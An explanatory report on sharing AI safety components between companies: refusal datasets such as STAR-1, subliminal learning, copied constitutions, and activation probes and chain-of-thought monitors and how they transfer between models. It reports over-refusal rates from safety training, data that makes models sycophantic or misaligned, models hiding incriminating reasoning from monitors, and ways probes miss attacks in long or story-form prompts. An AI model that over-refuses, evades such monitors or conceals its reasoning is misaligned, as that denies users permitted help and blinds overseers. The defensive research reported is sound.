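*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the best-known small safety datasets for reasoning models. The researchers collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, and the researchers wrote a policy for each based on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They then gave each request and the relevant policy to DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, which reasoned through the rules and wrote a reply. GPT-4o graded the results, and only 2,368 got full marks for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. The researchers cut these to 1,000 while keeping a mix of subjects and sources.

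They trained five reasoning models on the 1,000 examples. The safety score in the table is the average share of replies judged safe, mostly by Llama Guard, on four tests. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based, 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
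| Qwen-based, 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama-based, 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen-based, 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen-based, 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Safety rose by an average of 40 percentage points, while reasoning fell by about one. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took only 45 minutes on eight GPUs. This would be a very large safety improvement for a small developer whose reasoning model has little protection.

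However, DeepSeek had made all five models by training Qwen and Llama models on output from R1, which also wrote the replies in STAR-1. The results therefore can't show how well STAR-1 would work on a model that hadn't already learned to imitate R1.

Wang and colleagues also trained three ordinary Qwen and Llama chat models, which answer without writing out their reasoning first. Safety rose by 10.7 points with the full dataset, but by 14.3 points when the researchers removed R1's reasoning and kept only its answers. For three reasoning models, removing R1's reasoning from the training data lowered the safety score by an average of 18.5 points. A company that donated only one version of its data would therefore give some recipients the less effective one.

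STAR-1 also caused over-refusal. Two models trained on it answered only 68.9% of the XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. To reduce this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as similar but harmless ones and had R1 answer them. Adding up to 915 of these examples raised the share of harmless prompts answered to 78.1% but lowered the safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%. A company running a homework assistant would probably accept that tradeoff, but might still find it unacceptable to refuse a fifth of such harmless prompts.

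### The same examples on other models

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied STAR-1 to Alibaba's newer Qwen3 models and to three of the R1-trained models. The figures for harmful replies in this table are averages over three tests, and those for needless refusals come from XSTest.

| Model | Harmful replies | Needless refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 62.6% → 48.4% | 5.2% → 22.4% | 45.0% → 41.7% |
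| Qwen3 1.7B | 46.6% → 30.6% | 1.2% → 10.8% | 64.9% → 65.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.8% → 24.9% | 0.8% → 6.8% | 74.5% → 74.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.0% → 18.3% | 0.4% → 6.8% | 76.1% → 78.6% |
| R1-trained Qwen 1.5B | 67.0% → 63.1% | 0.0% → 1.2% | 53.8% → 52.2% |
| R1-trained Qwen 7B | 57.9% → 49.9% | 1.2% → 2.4% | 69.2% → 68.2% |
| R1-trained Llama 8B | 52.0% → 14.1% | 0.4% → 12.0% | 67.7% → 64.5% |

The last two models are about the same size and were both distilled from R1, but the same thousand examples cut harmful replies by 38 points on the Llama-based model and by only 8 on the Qwen-based one. The Llama-based model also lost more reasoning ability and refused more harmless requests.

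Lee and colleagues found much smaller gains than Wang and colleagues, even with the same model and test. On the StrongREJECT test, the R1-trained Qwen 7B began at about 36% safe in both studies, but it reached 99% in Wang and colleagues' experiment and 52% in Lee and colleagues'. The difference is probably due to the training method. Wang and colleagues adjusted all the model's weights, while Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The Llama-based model reached 96% on the same test even with LoRA, so it seems to have needed less training to learn the same behavior.

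Heavier training probably also explains why two studies disagree about over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that STAR-1 raised needless refusals on the R1-trained Qwen 7B from 1.6% to 36.4%, and that another method, SafePath, raised them to 41.2%. Lee and colleagues found a rate of only 2.4% with STAR-1 on the same model, but the model they trained was also far less safe. A developer given the dataset without the training settings could get either result.

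The loss of ability can also be much larger. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a different reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on STAR-1. Its safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.4%, but its reasoning score fell from 57.8% to 40.7%, a loss researchers call the safety tax. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, five times as high as Wang and colleagues' default, so the model may not account for all of the loss. Two other safety datasets lowered the reasoning score even further under the same settings. One of them, DirectRefusal, which teaches short refusals with almost no reasoning, reduced it to 18.5%.

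Donated data can even make a model less safe. SafeChain, an older dataset of about 40,000 examples, also contains replies by R1. Lee and colleagues found that training on it reduced harmful replies from 52.0% to 44.4% in the R1-trained Llama 8B, but increased them from 26.0% to 38.9% in Qwen3 8B. *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in larger models with a different judge. Training on SafeChain raised the share of plainly harmful requests handled safely from 60.4% to 79.3% for an R1-trained Qwen 14B, but lowered it from 93.6% to 76.6% for Qwen3 14B. Both Qwen3 models were safer than the R1-trained models to begin with, and training on less careful replies may have made them worse. A mediocre dataset is therefore a greater risk for a developer whose model is already fairly safe than for one whose model has no safeguards.

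### Answers in the recipient's own words

A recipient can avoid some of these problems by keeping the donated requests and having its own model write the replies. Xie and colleagues tried a mild version of this, in which s1.1-7B rewrote the donated reasoning and answers in its own words. When a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they used the original instead.

| Dataset | Safety, original | Safety, reworded | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, reworded |
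|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 99.5% | 96.3% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| R1-ACT | 98.4% | 98.4% | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| STAR-1 | 98.4% | 98.1% | 40.7% | 44.1% |

Rewording the datasets restored a lot of reasoning ability in the models trained on the two most damaging ones, but only 3.4 points in the model trained on STAR-1. All three models still scored below the 57.8% that s1.1-7B achieved before any safety training.

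Lee and colleagues went further and used no donated replies. Their method, ThinkSafe, adds a note to each harmful request saying that it is harmful and that the model should refuse. The model then writes its own reasoning and refusal. It answers harmless requests without the note. Llama Guard 3 removes any unsafe replies, and the researchers train the model on the rest with the note removed, so that it learns to refuse without being told to.

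The requests came from SafeChain, which allows a fairly direct comparison with R1's replies. On Qwen3 8B, the self-written replies cut harmful output to 5.6%, whereas R1's raised it to 38.9%. Reasoning scores were almost the same. The self-written data may have had an unfair advantage, though, because Llama Guard 3 both selected the training replies and judged the finished model. Young's tests showed how many harmful prompts that guard can miss, and a model trained on its choices may learn to produce text it accepts.

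Training a model on its own refusals should change it less than training it on another company's. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with a short refusal 30% of the time, a long refusal 10% of the time and harmful help 60% of the time. If the developer discards the harmful replies and trains on the rest, the model should learn to give the short refusal 75% of the time and the long one 25%. If the developer instead uses another company's data, which contains only long refusals, the model has to learn to give those every time. Both outcomes are equally safe, but the second is further from the original model. KL divergence, the standard measure of this distance, is 0.92 for the model's own refusals and 2.30 for the other company's.

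Lee and colleagues prove that training on the model's own acceptable replies, in their original proportions, always gives the smallest distance. The note telling the model to refuse changes those proportions somewhat, so their method only approximates this ideal. They also caution that a small distance doesn't guarantee good performance. Their measurements fit the theory. Qwen3 1.7B's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it seems to be choosing between at each step, was 7.35 on the STAR-1 replies and 1.55 on its own.

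In another experiment, two small models from different families trained on each other's self-written data. Qwen3 1.7B's reasoning score fell 22.6 points when it trained on replies from the R1-trained Qwen 1.5B, compared with half a point when it trained on its own. The R1-trained model, however, became safer with replies from the more careful Qwen3 than with its own. Its combined score for harmful replies and needless refusals improved by 14.3 points with Qwen3's data and 8 points with its own, although Qwen3's data also worsened its reasoning.

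STAR-1 gave a similar result on the R1-trained Llama 8B. It led to fewer harmful replies than ThinkSafe (14.1% against 24.9%), but more needless refusals (12.0% against 1.6%) and a lower reasoning score. The developers of a medical chatbot and a children's toy might reasonably choose different datasets for the same base model.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared students that had learned from different reasoning models and found that a larger or more capable teacher didn't always produce a safer student. However, large students tended to lose more general ability when they learned from small teachers.

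Self-written data works only if the model already has some idea of what is harmful. This seems common, since Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make their model refuse effectively. Lee and colleagues warn that a base model without earlier safety training may lack this knowledge. The developer of such a model would need someone else's answers more, and would have to accept some of the side effects.

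### Hidden traits in unrelated data

A donated dataset may also carry traits that aren't visible in its text. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as eagles, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list and trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no special instructions.

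When the researchers asked about favourite animals, the student in many cases named the teacher's favourite more often than the control did. In a similar test with politicians, a Qwen2.5 7B student whose teacher admired Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. It also reversed for some animals, with Qwen students naming dogs, elephants and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals.

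Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Training a teacher to express a love of eagles changes its weights slightly, which alters everything it writes, including the numbers it generates. Training a student with the same starting weights to match those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction, which also makes it more likely to express a love of eagles. In a model with different starting weights, the changes needed to match the numbers are generally unrelated to eagles. They found that traits passed between copies of one base model but generally not between unrelated models.

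Tang, Anand and Paulo have since found exceptions (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). They trained many small student models on number lists and counted those that were more likely than any control student to name the teacher's animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
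| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but without one it was much rarer and usually tiny. Among the outliers, one student gained 61 points from a Pythia teacher with different starting weights. Most of these models were very small, and in some of the strongest transfers, the student trained for so long that its general language ability deteriorated.

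Transfer between different models was more common, occurring in 26 of 30 pairings, when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A donated file of requests and replies doesn't include those probabilities, so the number-list results are a better guide to what would happen if companies exchanged datasets.

This is fairly reassuring for a company with its own base model. Its model can learn an explicit lesson, such as declining to write a phishing email, from the content of another developer's data, but mostly won't pick up quirks hidden in the teacher model's choice of words. Many smaller developers build on the same few Qwen and Llama models, so they would be more exposed to each other's quirks. However, replies from a closely related model are likely to do less damage to the recipient model's abilities, for much the same reason that they can carry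 more hidden traits.

Preference data needs more caution. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on selected pairs from an existing public dataset made several student models more sycophantic or misaligned. The signal lies in which ordinary-language replies the selection favours, and it transferred between models much more easily than the signal in the number lists did. The paper also presents an auditing method that detected the traits in the data.

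### Copying the rules instead of the examples

Some companies publish the rules they aim to teach their models in training. Anthropic's constitution describes the values and priorities it wants Claude to have. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. These documents are the easiest safety components to copy because they are plain text and don't depend on any model's weights, format or software.

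Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* (2026) under a Creative Commons CC0 1.0 deed, giving up its copyright as far as the law allows. A competitor can copy, edit or sell the text without asking permission or crediting Anthropic. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI applied CC0 to the version it announced and invited other developers to adapt it.

Copying Claude's constitution would not reproduce Claude's behaviour, because most of the work is turning the text into training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document to create synthetic training data and rank responses. Claude models write some of this data by simulating conversations in which the guidelines apply (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Another company's model would generate different conversations and interpret the guidelines differently, and the company would then train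 a different base model on the results.

Suppose two companies generate training examples from the same document, which requires a model to give adults frank medical information but to take care with anyone who might be at risk. One company's model might write examples in which the assistant answers a question about sleeping-pill doses directly, while the other's might write examples in which it first asks why the user wants to know. Both sets of examples follow the document, but after training on thousands of them, the two companies' products would respond quite differently to the same worried parent.

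Wu and colleagues provide some evidence from a much shorter set of rules. They wrote five safety rules based on OpenAI's specifications, added general rules about being helpful, and gave the same text to two models of the same size. They then tested both with two attacks that hide harmful requests in computer code. The R1-trained Qwen 14B was safe in 66.4% of cases on CodeAttack and 72.8% on CodeChameleon. Qwen3 14B scored 93.0% and 50.3%, so each model was weaker against a different attack under the same rules. After each model trained on data it had written under those rules, the gap between them shrank to about 5 points on CodeChameleon but was still 22 points on CodeAttack.

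The helpfulness rules were necessary because safety rules alone had made the models refuse too much. A company that copied only the safety rules from a competitor's document would probably have the same problem.

Different sets of principles can also explain the same preferences about equally well. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes an experiment in which a DeepSeek model and GPT-4o-mini each wrote a list of principles to explain the same set of human preferences between replies. The lists predicted new preferences with similar accuracy, at 65.7% and 66.0%, but their content differed substantially. A company therefore can't assume that two models with similar behaviour follow the same principles, or that adopting a competitor's text will reproduce the choices of the competitor's model. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully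 fit its constitution.

Published rules are still useful to competitors. The STAR-1 researchers started from detailed usage rules, although they trained models on examples.

### Permission to use the data, and reasons to trust it

A company that owns its refusal data can license it to anyone, but another company's model has often written part of that data. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. These terms are mainly a defence against low-cost imitation, but they cover refusals too. Claude's constitution has a CC0 licence, so a competitor may copy it freely, though asking Claude to turn it into training examples for a rival model would raise the same problem.

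Research datasets have mixed origins and often carry their own restrictions. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the harmless requests they added to STAR-1 to reduce over-refusal, and they planned to release the dataset for non-commercial research only. A company could study how they made it but would need permission to train a commercial product on it. Donors could resolve much of the uncertainty about origins and permissions by recording which model wrote each example and explicitly permitting use for safety training. Guard classifiers trained on similar data raise the same concerns.

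Alternatively, a company could share its method and let the recipient generate the data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved general ability. A recipient that used such a method with its own model would avoid the restrictions on using a competitor's outputs, and probably some of the safety tax.

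Getting permission to use a competitor's training data is easier than establishing that the data can be trusted. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Donors could also pass on problems by accident. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by teacher models with a special preference from those generated by ordinary teachers, it scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50. A reviewer who read such data would learn nothing about the trait it carried.

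A recipient can instead train a trial copy of its model on the donated data. It needs to audit the copy with scenarios the donor has never seen, rather than rely on the donor's own tests. Anthropic found that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests improved the score on that test but didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Donated examples that resemble a public benchmark could have the same effect.

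## Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Developers can monitor a model's activations, its internal calculations, for signs of trouble without changing the model. They usually do this with a probe, which can be as small as a few kilobytes. That makes it easy to send to a competitor, but each probe is fitted to one particular model's activations. Researchers have found ways to translate probes between models, with mixed results for safety monitoring. Google and Anthropic both use probes in their products, but they have mostly published the method for making them.

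### How a probe scores a message

A language model processes text in a stack of layers and, after each one, has a list of activations, the vector h, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe consists of a matching list of weights, w, and a single offset, b:

score = w·h + b

The dot means the software multiplies each weight by the activation in the same position and adds up the results. If w = (2, −1), h = (3, 3) and b = −1, the score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 3 − 1 = 2. The software flags the message if the score reaches a threshold.

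To train a probe, a developer runs labelled harmful and harmless messages through the model and records the activations at one or more layers. Standard statistical software then finds the w and b that best separate the two groups. A few hundred examples can be enough, and training the probe doesn't change the model.

### Why a copied probe fails

A probe with 4,096 weights won't run on the recipient's model if that model has 5,120 numbers in each vector. Vectors of equal length aren't enough for the probe to work, because nothing in separate training makes two models use the same position for the same thing. The seventh number might rise with violent language in one model and with French text in another, and most concepts are spread over many positions.

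*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested probes copied between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same vector length and number of layers. The copied probes did no better than chance. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared the weights of probes trained on Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.02 for every pair. Two random lists of 4,096 numbers would typically have a similarity about that far from 0.

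### Translating a probe, and why steering needs a different map

The usual remedy is to learn how the two models' activations correspond. A developer runs the old and new models on the same texts and fits a matrix M, plus a constant vector c, that predicts the old model's activations from the new model's:

h_old ≈ M h_new + c

Substituting this into the old probe's formula gives:

score ≈ w·(M h_new + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_new + (w·c + b)

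The new probe's weights are therefore Mᵀw, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged, and its offset is w·c + b.

Suppose the old model has two activations and the new one has three. The old probe is the one above, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The rows of M are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and c is zero. Each weight of the new probe comes from one column of M:

- first weight: 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2
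- second weight: 0 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = −1
- third weight: 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3

If a message produces the activations (1, 2, 1) in the new model, the new probe gives 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 − 1 = 2. Mapping the activations back gives M h_new = (3, 3), which the old probe also scores as 2. A developer could instead keep the old probe and map every new activation into the old model's activation space. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) does this with a probe for false answers to trivia questions.

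Developers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse more often. Reusing the vector in a new model requires a map in the opposite direction, because the developer has to convert a change in the old model's activations into the corresponding change in the new model's. This map is a second matrix, N, that predicts new activations from old ones.

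Suppose the old steering vector is (1, 1), and N turns it into (1, 1, 0). M maps (1, 1, 0) back to (1, 1), so the new model moves in the intended direction. If the developer had used the probe rule by mistake, the result would have been Mᵀ(1, 1) = (1, 1, 3), which M maps to (7, 4), so the new model would have moved in a noticeably different direction.

The texts used to fit these maps need no labels and don't have to be dangerous. *PRISM* (2026), which moved steering directions from small models to larger models in the same family, fitted its maps on harmless inputs only. A company could receive a probe for biological weapons requests without receiving the requests used to train it. But fitting a map requires activations from both models, and competitors may not want to exchange those.

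### How much survives between model families

Early work focused on steering. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) learned a separate map for each pair of models they tested, drawn from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They transferred steering vectors that made models refuse harmful requests or ignore a planted trigger for bad behaviour, and vectors from smaller models could change larger ones as intended. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors from a small Gemma 2 model to a larger one to change the language of its replies. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, even though both models belong to the same family.

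Most of these studies moved only one kind of component or tested probes and steering on different pairs of models, so they couldn't show which transfers better. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the two directly on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted maps on 12,800 neutral texts, then moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair in both directions.

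The metric for the probes was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50%. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over guessing that the recipient's own probe had. If the recipient's own probe scored 97%, a transferred probe that kept 85% of that 47-point advantage would score about 90%. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the recipient's own vector, and did relatively worse than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

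The two percentages measure different things, and the 12 comparisons involve only three models, so this is only a tendency. Part of the steering loss may come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than the neutral ones. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a probe that detects a behaviour can also control it. Even within one model, steering with the best truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

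Truthfulness and sentiment are also easier to test than most safety problems. *Rift* (2026) reports that deception probes moved between model families had an average AUROC of 93.3%, but the result was less certain once the researchers controlled for text length. A probe that partly measures length could seem to transfer between models just because every model represents length.

Bakker and Louizos avoid pairwise maps by using anchors, a fixed set of example texts that every model reads. They describe each new message by the angles between its activations and those of each anchor, which measure how similar they are. With 600 anchors, every model produces a list of 600 angles in the same order, whatever the length of its activation vectors. They train the probe on these angles in one model and use it unchanged in another.

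Using anchor texts may suit competitors better than a fitted map, because neither company would have to show the other any activations. The donor would hand over the anchor texts and the probe, and the recipient would run the texts through its own model.

The researchers tested such probes on two safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. The first two rows of the table are averages over six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The other rows show models from families that were not used to develop the probes.

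| Model and probe | BeaverTails, AUROC | Toxic-chat, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, each with its own probe | 94.9% | 87.5% |
| Six models, each with another's probe | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B, with another's probe | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, with another's probe | 63.0% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with another's probe | 57.5% | 66.9% |

On Gemma and gpt-oss, the transferred probes were too weak to be very useful. The BeaverTails figures for the three outside models are uncertain because at most 4.8% of their replies were unsafe, which left few examples to detect. The probes also lost more performance when the researchers measured recall with false alarms limited to 10%, which is closer to how a product would use a probe. Because Llama Guard 3 supplied the labels, the probes learned to predict its labels, including its mistakes.

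A probe can fail to transfer even when the recipient's model contains the relevant information. Probes trained on other models couldn't predict whether gpt-oss would solve a mathematics problem (52.4%), but a probe trained on gpt-oss itself reached about 78%. A company whose borrowed probe fails may therefore succeed by training its own.

### Models with a common ancestor, and the threshold problem

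Smaller developers who build on the same Qwen and Llama base models may be able to copy a monitor without changing it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, then used them unchanged on each base model's chat version and on a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained from it. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by no more than 2.7 points on the main test. However, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of a separate set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, so a developer who copied them would get a fairly crude monitor.

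In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found less reassuring results. After light fine-tuning of a Gemma or Qwen model, the AUROC of unchanged probes fell by at least 5 points in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Compressing the models without further training rarely caused such a drop. Across all the updates, probes for private information had large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes. The probes for unsafe requests used XSTest, the dataset on which Tsatsos trained his probes, so his good results may not extend to other kinds of monitor.

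AUROC can also hide a serious failure because it measures only the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but many more harmless messages are flagged. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated or further-trained version. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC in their main tests never changed by more than 0.6 points.

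Duan repaired the damaged probes with a map between the old and updated models, much like M above, and this restored AUROC without new labels. But Shire and Kim found that such a map usually left the false alarm rate far from its target. The recipient also has to set a new threshold. To flag 1% of harmless messages, it can score 1,000 of its own harmless messages and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. This requires no harmful examples, though the recipient still needs some to measure how many attacks the probe misses.

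### Internal readings compared with text guards

A company has less reason to use a probe if a text guard performs as well. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, compared the two approaches on eight sets of prompts. Their monitor, HERALD, learns a separate direction for harmfulness at each layer and measures how closely the prompt's activations align with it. This alignment tends to rise steadily from the early layers to the late ones for harmful prompts, but stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. HERALD summarises the pattern in seven numbers, such as the layer at which the rise begins, and a very small classifier uses them to classify the prompt as harmful or harmless.

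The researchers trained HERALD separately for four models, using the same method and public dataset each time. They compared it with four unnamed text guards, and the table includes the two strongest.

| Monitor | Average F1, eight tests | F1 on disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| HERALD on OLMo 2 7B | 89.3% | 98.4% |
| HERALD on Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3% | 95.8% |
| HERALD on Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 94.3% |
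| HERALD on Qwen3 8B | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| Text guard C | 84.4% | 96.9% |
| Text guard D | 90.3% | 96.4% |

The paper gives guard D's average as 87.8%, which would put it behind HERALD on OLMo, but the guard's eight individual scores average 90.3%. That makes guard D, the best text guard, slightly more accurate overall than any version of HERALD, and it could protect all four models without retraining. The paper also says that HERALD beat every guard on disguised attacks whichever model it ran on, but the paper's figures show this only for OLMo.

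HERALD's advantage is that it needs only about 262 kilobytes for a typical model, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a text guard with 7 billion weights. Its results also show that a shared method can work better on some models than others, since the same procedure and data produced average scores that differed by almost 5 points between models.

### Probes in Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of their probes in January 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and offers the team's experience as a case study for other developers. The findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

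The main difficulty was prompt length. A simple linear probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because a short harmful passage has little effect on the average. Training on long prompts helped but took 22 times the resources. The researchers instead kept the training prompts short and had the probe use its highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens. This version missed 3% of the long attacks. It still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier on the same text, missed 21%.

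Google got its best results by combining a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model writes its reply. If a running average of the probe's score gets too high, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe referred about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In an estimated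 1,736 hours of trying to defeat the system, people found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the probe adds about 1% more computation. The probe adds so little because it reads activations that Claude has already calculated to write its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-weight model needs fewer than 400,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

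For the same reason, the probe depends on that particular model. Anthropic's researchers used one probe for Claude Sonnet 4 in their experiments and another for Sonnet 4.5 in production. When they compared two text classifiers, they were much less concerned about the main model, and ran one classifier in front of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the other in front of Claude Opus 4. A company that replaces its main model every few months would have to retrain or at least recheck its probes each time. A company that rents a competitor's model through an API usually can't see the activations, so it can't use a probe unless the competitor runs it.

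A probe can still be useful alongside a shared text guard. On attempted jailbreaks, the scores of Anthropic's probe correlated less with an outside classifier's scores than two outside classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the small text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. If many companies relied on the same guard, those that added their own probes would probably be less exposed to its mistakes.

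### Sharing a probe or sharing its recipe

A finished probe consists of its weights, an offset, a threshold and instructions on which layers to read. It is most useful to a company running the same open-weight model or a closely related one. Other companies need a fitted map or a probe trained on anchors, and the results for Gemma and gpt-oss show how poorly a probe can transfer.

The recipe consists of the labelled examples and the training method. The recipient runs the examples through its own model and trains a new probe, which avoids the problem of matching activations. This doesn't have to take much data. On one test, HERALD scored 79.6% on Llama with 100 examples of each kind, 84.1% with 1,000, and 86.3% with the full dataset. The recipient needs access to its own model's activations and someone who can train and check the probe, but any company that develops its own model should have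 both.

Developers can share a monitor's design more easily than the examples used to train it. Google's training data includes its users' messages, with identifying details removed, and attack prompts labelled by security experts, while Anthropic's training data concerns weapons. A competitor can copy the designs from both papers but will probably have to collect much of the data itself. If the examples are too dangerous to share, it may be better to share a finished probe with a map fitted on harmless texts, even though it is less accurate.

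Labels can also become wrong when the model changes. Labels on prompts carry over if the two companies' policies agree, because a request for a nerve agent recipe is harmful whichever model receives it. As in red-teaming, labels on a model's own behaviour don't carry over. The recipient has to collect and label new replies, as Bakker and Louizos did for each model in their safety tests. Otherwise a deception probe could learn to flag scenarios in which the recipient's model is honest.

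### Monitors that read written reasoning

Some monitors read a model's chain of thought instead. Like other text-only components, such a monitor can run on a competitor's model without a map or new training. It is useful only if that model writes out its real reasoning in words the monitor can interpret, which depends on how the developer trains the model. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to leave out incriminating reasoning without behaving any better. If a model did most of its reasoning in its activations, the monitor would have almost nothing to read, though a probe might still work.

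The monitor also has to have access to the full reasoning. Some companies show customers only a summary, partly to stop competitors from training on the full text, and a summary may omit the one sentence a monitor needs. A developer can run a shared monitor on the original reasoning inside its own systems, but an outside auditor would need special access. Besides agreeing on the software, companies that wanted to rely on a common reasoning monitor would each have to keep their models' reasoning readable, even when a different way of training would make the models faster or more capable.

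## How rival companies came to share TLS encryption and image hashes

Technology companies shared security tools with their competitors long before AI chatbots were on the market. In the 1990s, browser makers settled on one method of encrypting web traffic, now called TLS. Since about 2010, social networks have used a common set of digital fingerprints, or hashes, to find known images of child abuse. Both arrangements have lasted, even though a bug in a free code library left many of the web's most popular sites open to attack and people have complained that outsiders can't inspect the lists of hashes. Some of the conditions that made these arrangements work are missing for AI safety components.

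### How SSL and PCT became TLS

Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, needed to let people send a credit card number to a website without strangers reading it. Feisty Duck's *The Legend of Kipp Hickman* credits one engineer with designing and building Netscape's protocol, SSL (Secure Sockets Layer), in about three months. Netscape released SSL 2 with its Navigator 1.1 browser in March 1995, after dropping an earlier version that had serious flaws.

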